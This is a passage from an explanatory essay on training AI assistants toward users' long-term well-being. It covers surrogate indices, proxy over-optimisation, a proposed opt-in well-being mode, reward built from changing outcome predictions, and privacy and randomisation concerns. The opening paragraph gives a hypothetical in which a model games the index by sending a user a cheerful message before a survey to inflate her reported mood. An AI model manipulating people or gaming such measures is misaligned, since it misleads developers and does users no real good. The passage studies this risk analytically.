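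A model trained on the café index could do something similar. If it learned to send the accountant a cheerful message on the morning of the survey and raised her reported mood from 6 to 8, her index would rise by 8 points without any change in her future. That rise is twice the difference between the two original answers. The old records were accurate, but they came from people whose mood nobody was trying to influence. This is over-optimisation again, except that the proxy is a predicted outcome instead of a rating.

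The closest real test of optimising an index, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), used customers' revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen with a surrogate index did better than the company's existing policy, while one chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on it. This is encouraging evidence for using an index rather than a raw early measure. But a policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions has far fewer ways to exploit an index than a language model that can write anything.

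Some early measures are harder to exploit than others. For example, it is harder for a chatbot to inflate a person's bank balance than their reported mood. Angelucci and colleagues sent participants a weekly message asking them to choose a happy, neutral or sad emoji, and the answers correlated strongly with longer mental health surveys. They suggest such messages as a quick, cheap way to evaluate future apps. But nobody in that trial was training the chatbot to get happy emojis from participants, and the correlation might not hold if somebody did.

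The experts at the workshop preferred to learn the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments, because ordinary records contain too many hidden causes. This requires at least one long experiment for each early measure in the index, and probably many more for a precise estimate. Few platforms have enough, and no developer seems to have published a collection of this kind for advice. Even one long trial can be a valuable check. A developer could train a model on the index for a while, randomly give people the old or new model, and wait to see whether real outcomes improved as much as the index predicted. If they did not, further training on the same index would probably make the problem worse.

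### A mode trained for long-term well-being

These methods all require people to report back, but most assistants never ask them to. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode that would use such reports. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think problems through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. The developer would have to publish what each mode is trained for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

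They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest would reward features of individual replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. Researchers would first need to check that these features lead to better outcomes, because the British trial's safety instructions drew on established methods of therapy and goal-setting but made no measurable difference to well-being.

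The second signal is a provisional score from a model that predicts the eventual outcome. The reward for each reply would be the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 0.50 to 0.56 after a reply, the reward is 0.06, and if it falls to 0.53 after the next reply, the reward is -0.03. When the real outcome arrives, the developer adds it to the total and subtracts the last prediction. The intermediate predictions then cancel out, so a poor predictor slows learning but does not change which behaviour gets the highest total reward. This no longer holds if the developer never collects the real outcome and uses only the prediction, as with a surrogate index.

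The most expensive signal would come from comparing whole conversations by how people felt about them later, and favouring those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

One objection is that such a mode would be paternalistic. If the accountant wants help opening a café and the assistant keeps bringing up her savings, it may be imposing its developer's view of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that she would have chosen to be challenged, that the assistant should base its objections on goals she has stated, and that she could overrule it or switch modes. They concede that this doesn't remove the problem, because a mode's name and the default settings also influence people. Calling a mode "well-being", for example, suggests that declining it is a worse choice.

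Privacy is a more practical difficulty. To learn whether the advice worked, the developer might need to track the accountant's income, mood and marriage for years. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives over the long term without anyone checking how. This is a fair reply, but collecting less about a person's life makes the surrogate index less credible.

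Even if the accountant agrees to answer questions about her marriage, her answers will describe her husband, who has not agreed to take part. People who choose the mode will also differ from those who don't, and may already be more determined to change, so comparing the two groups would repeat the mistake of comparing people who followed advice with people who ignored it. To find out whether the mode helps, the developer would have to assign it at random among people who want it, after telling them that chance will decide which kind of advice they get.
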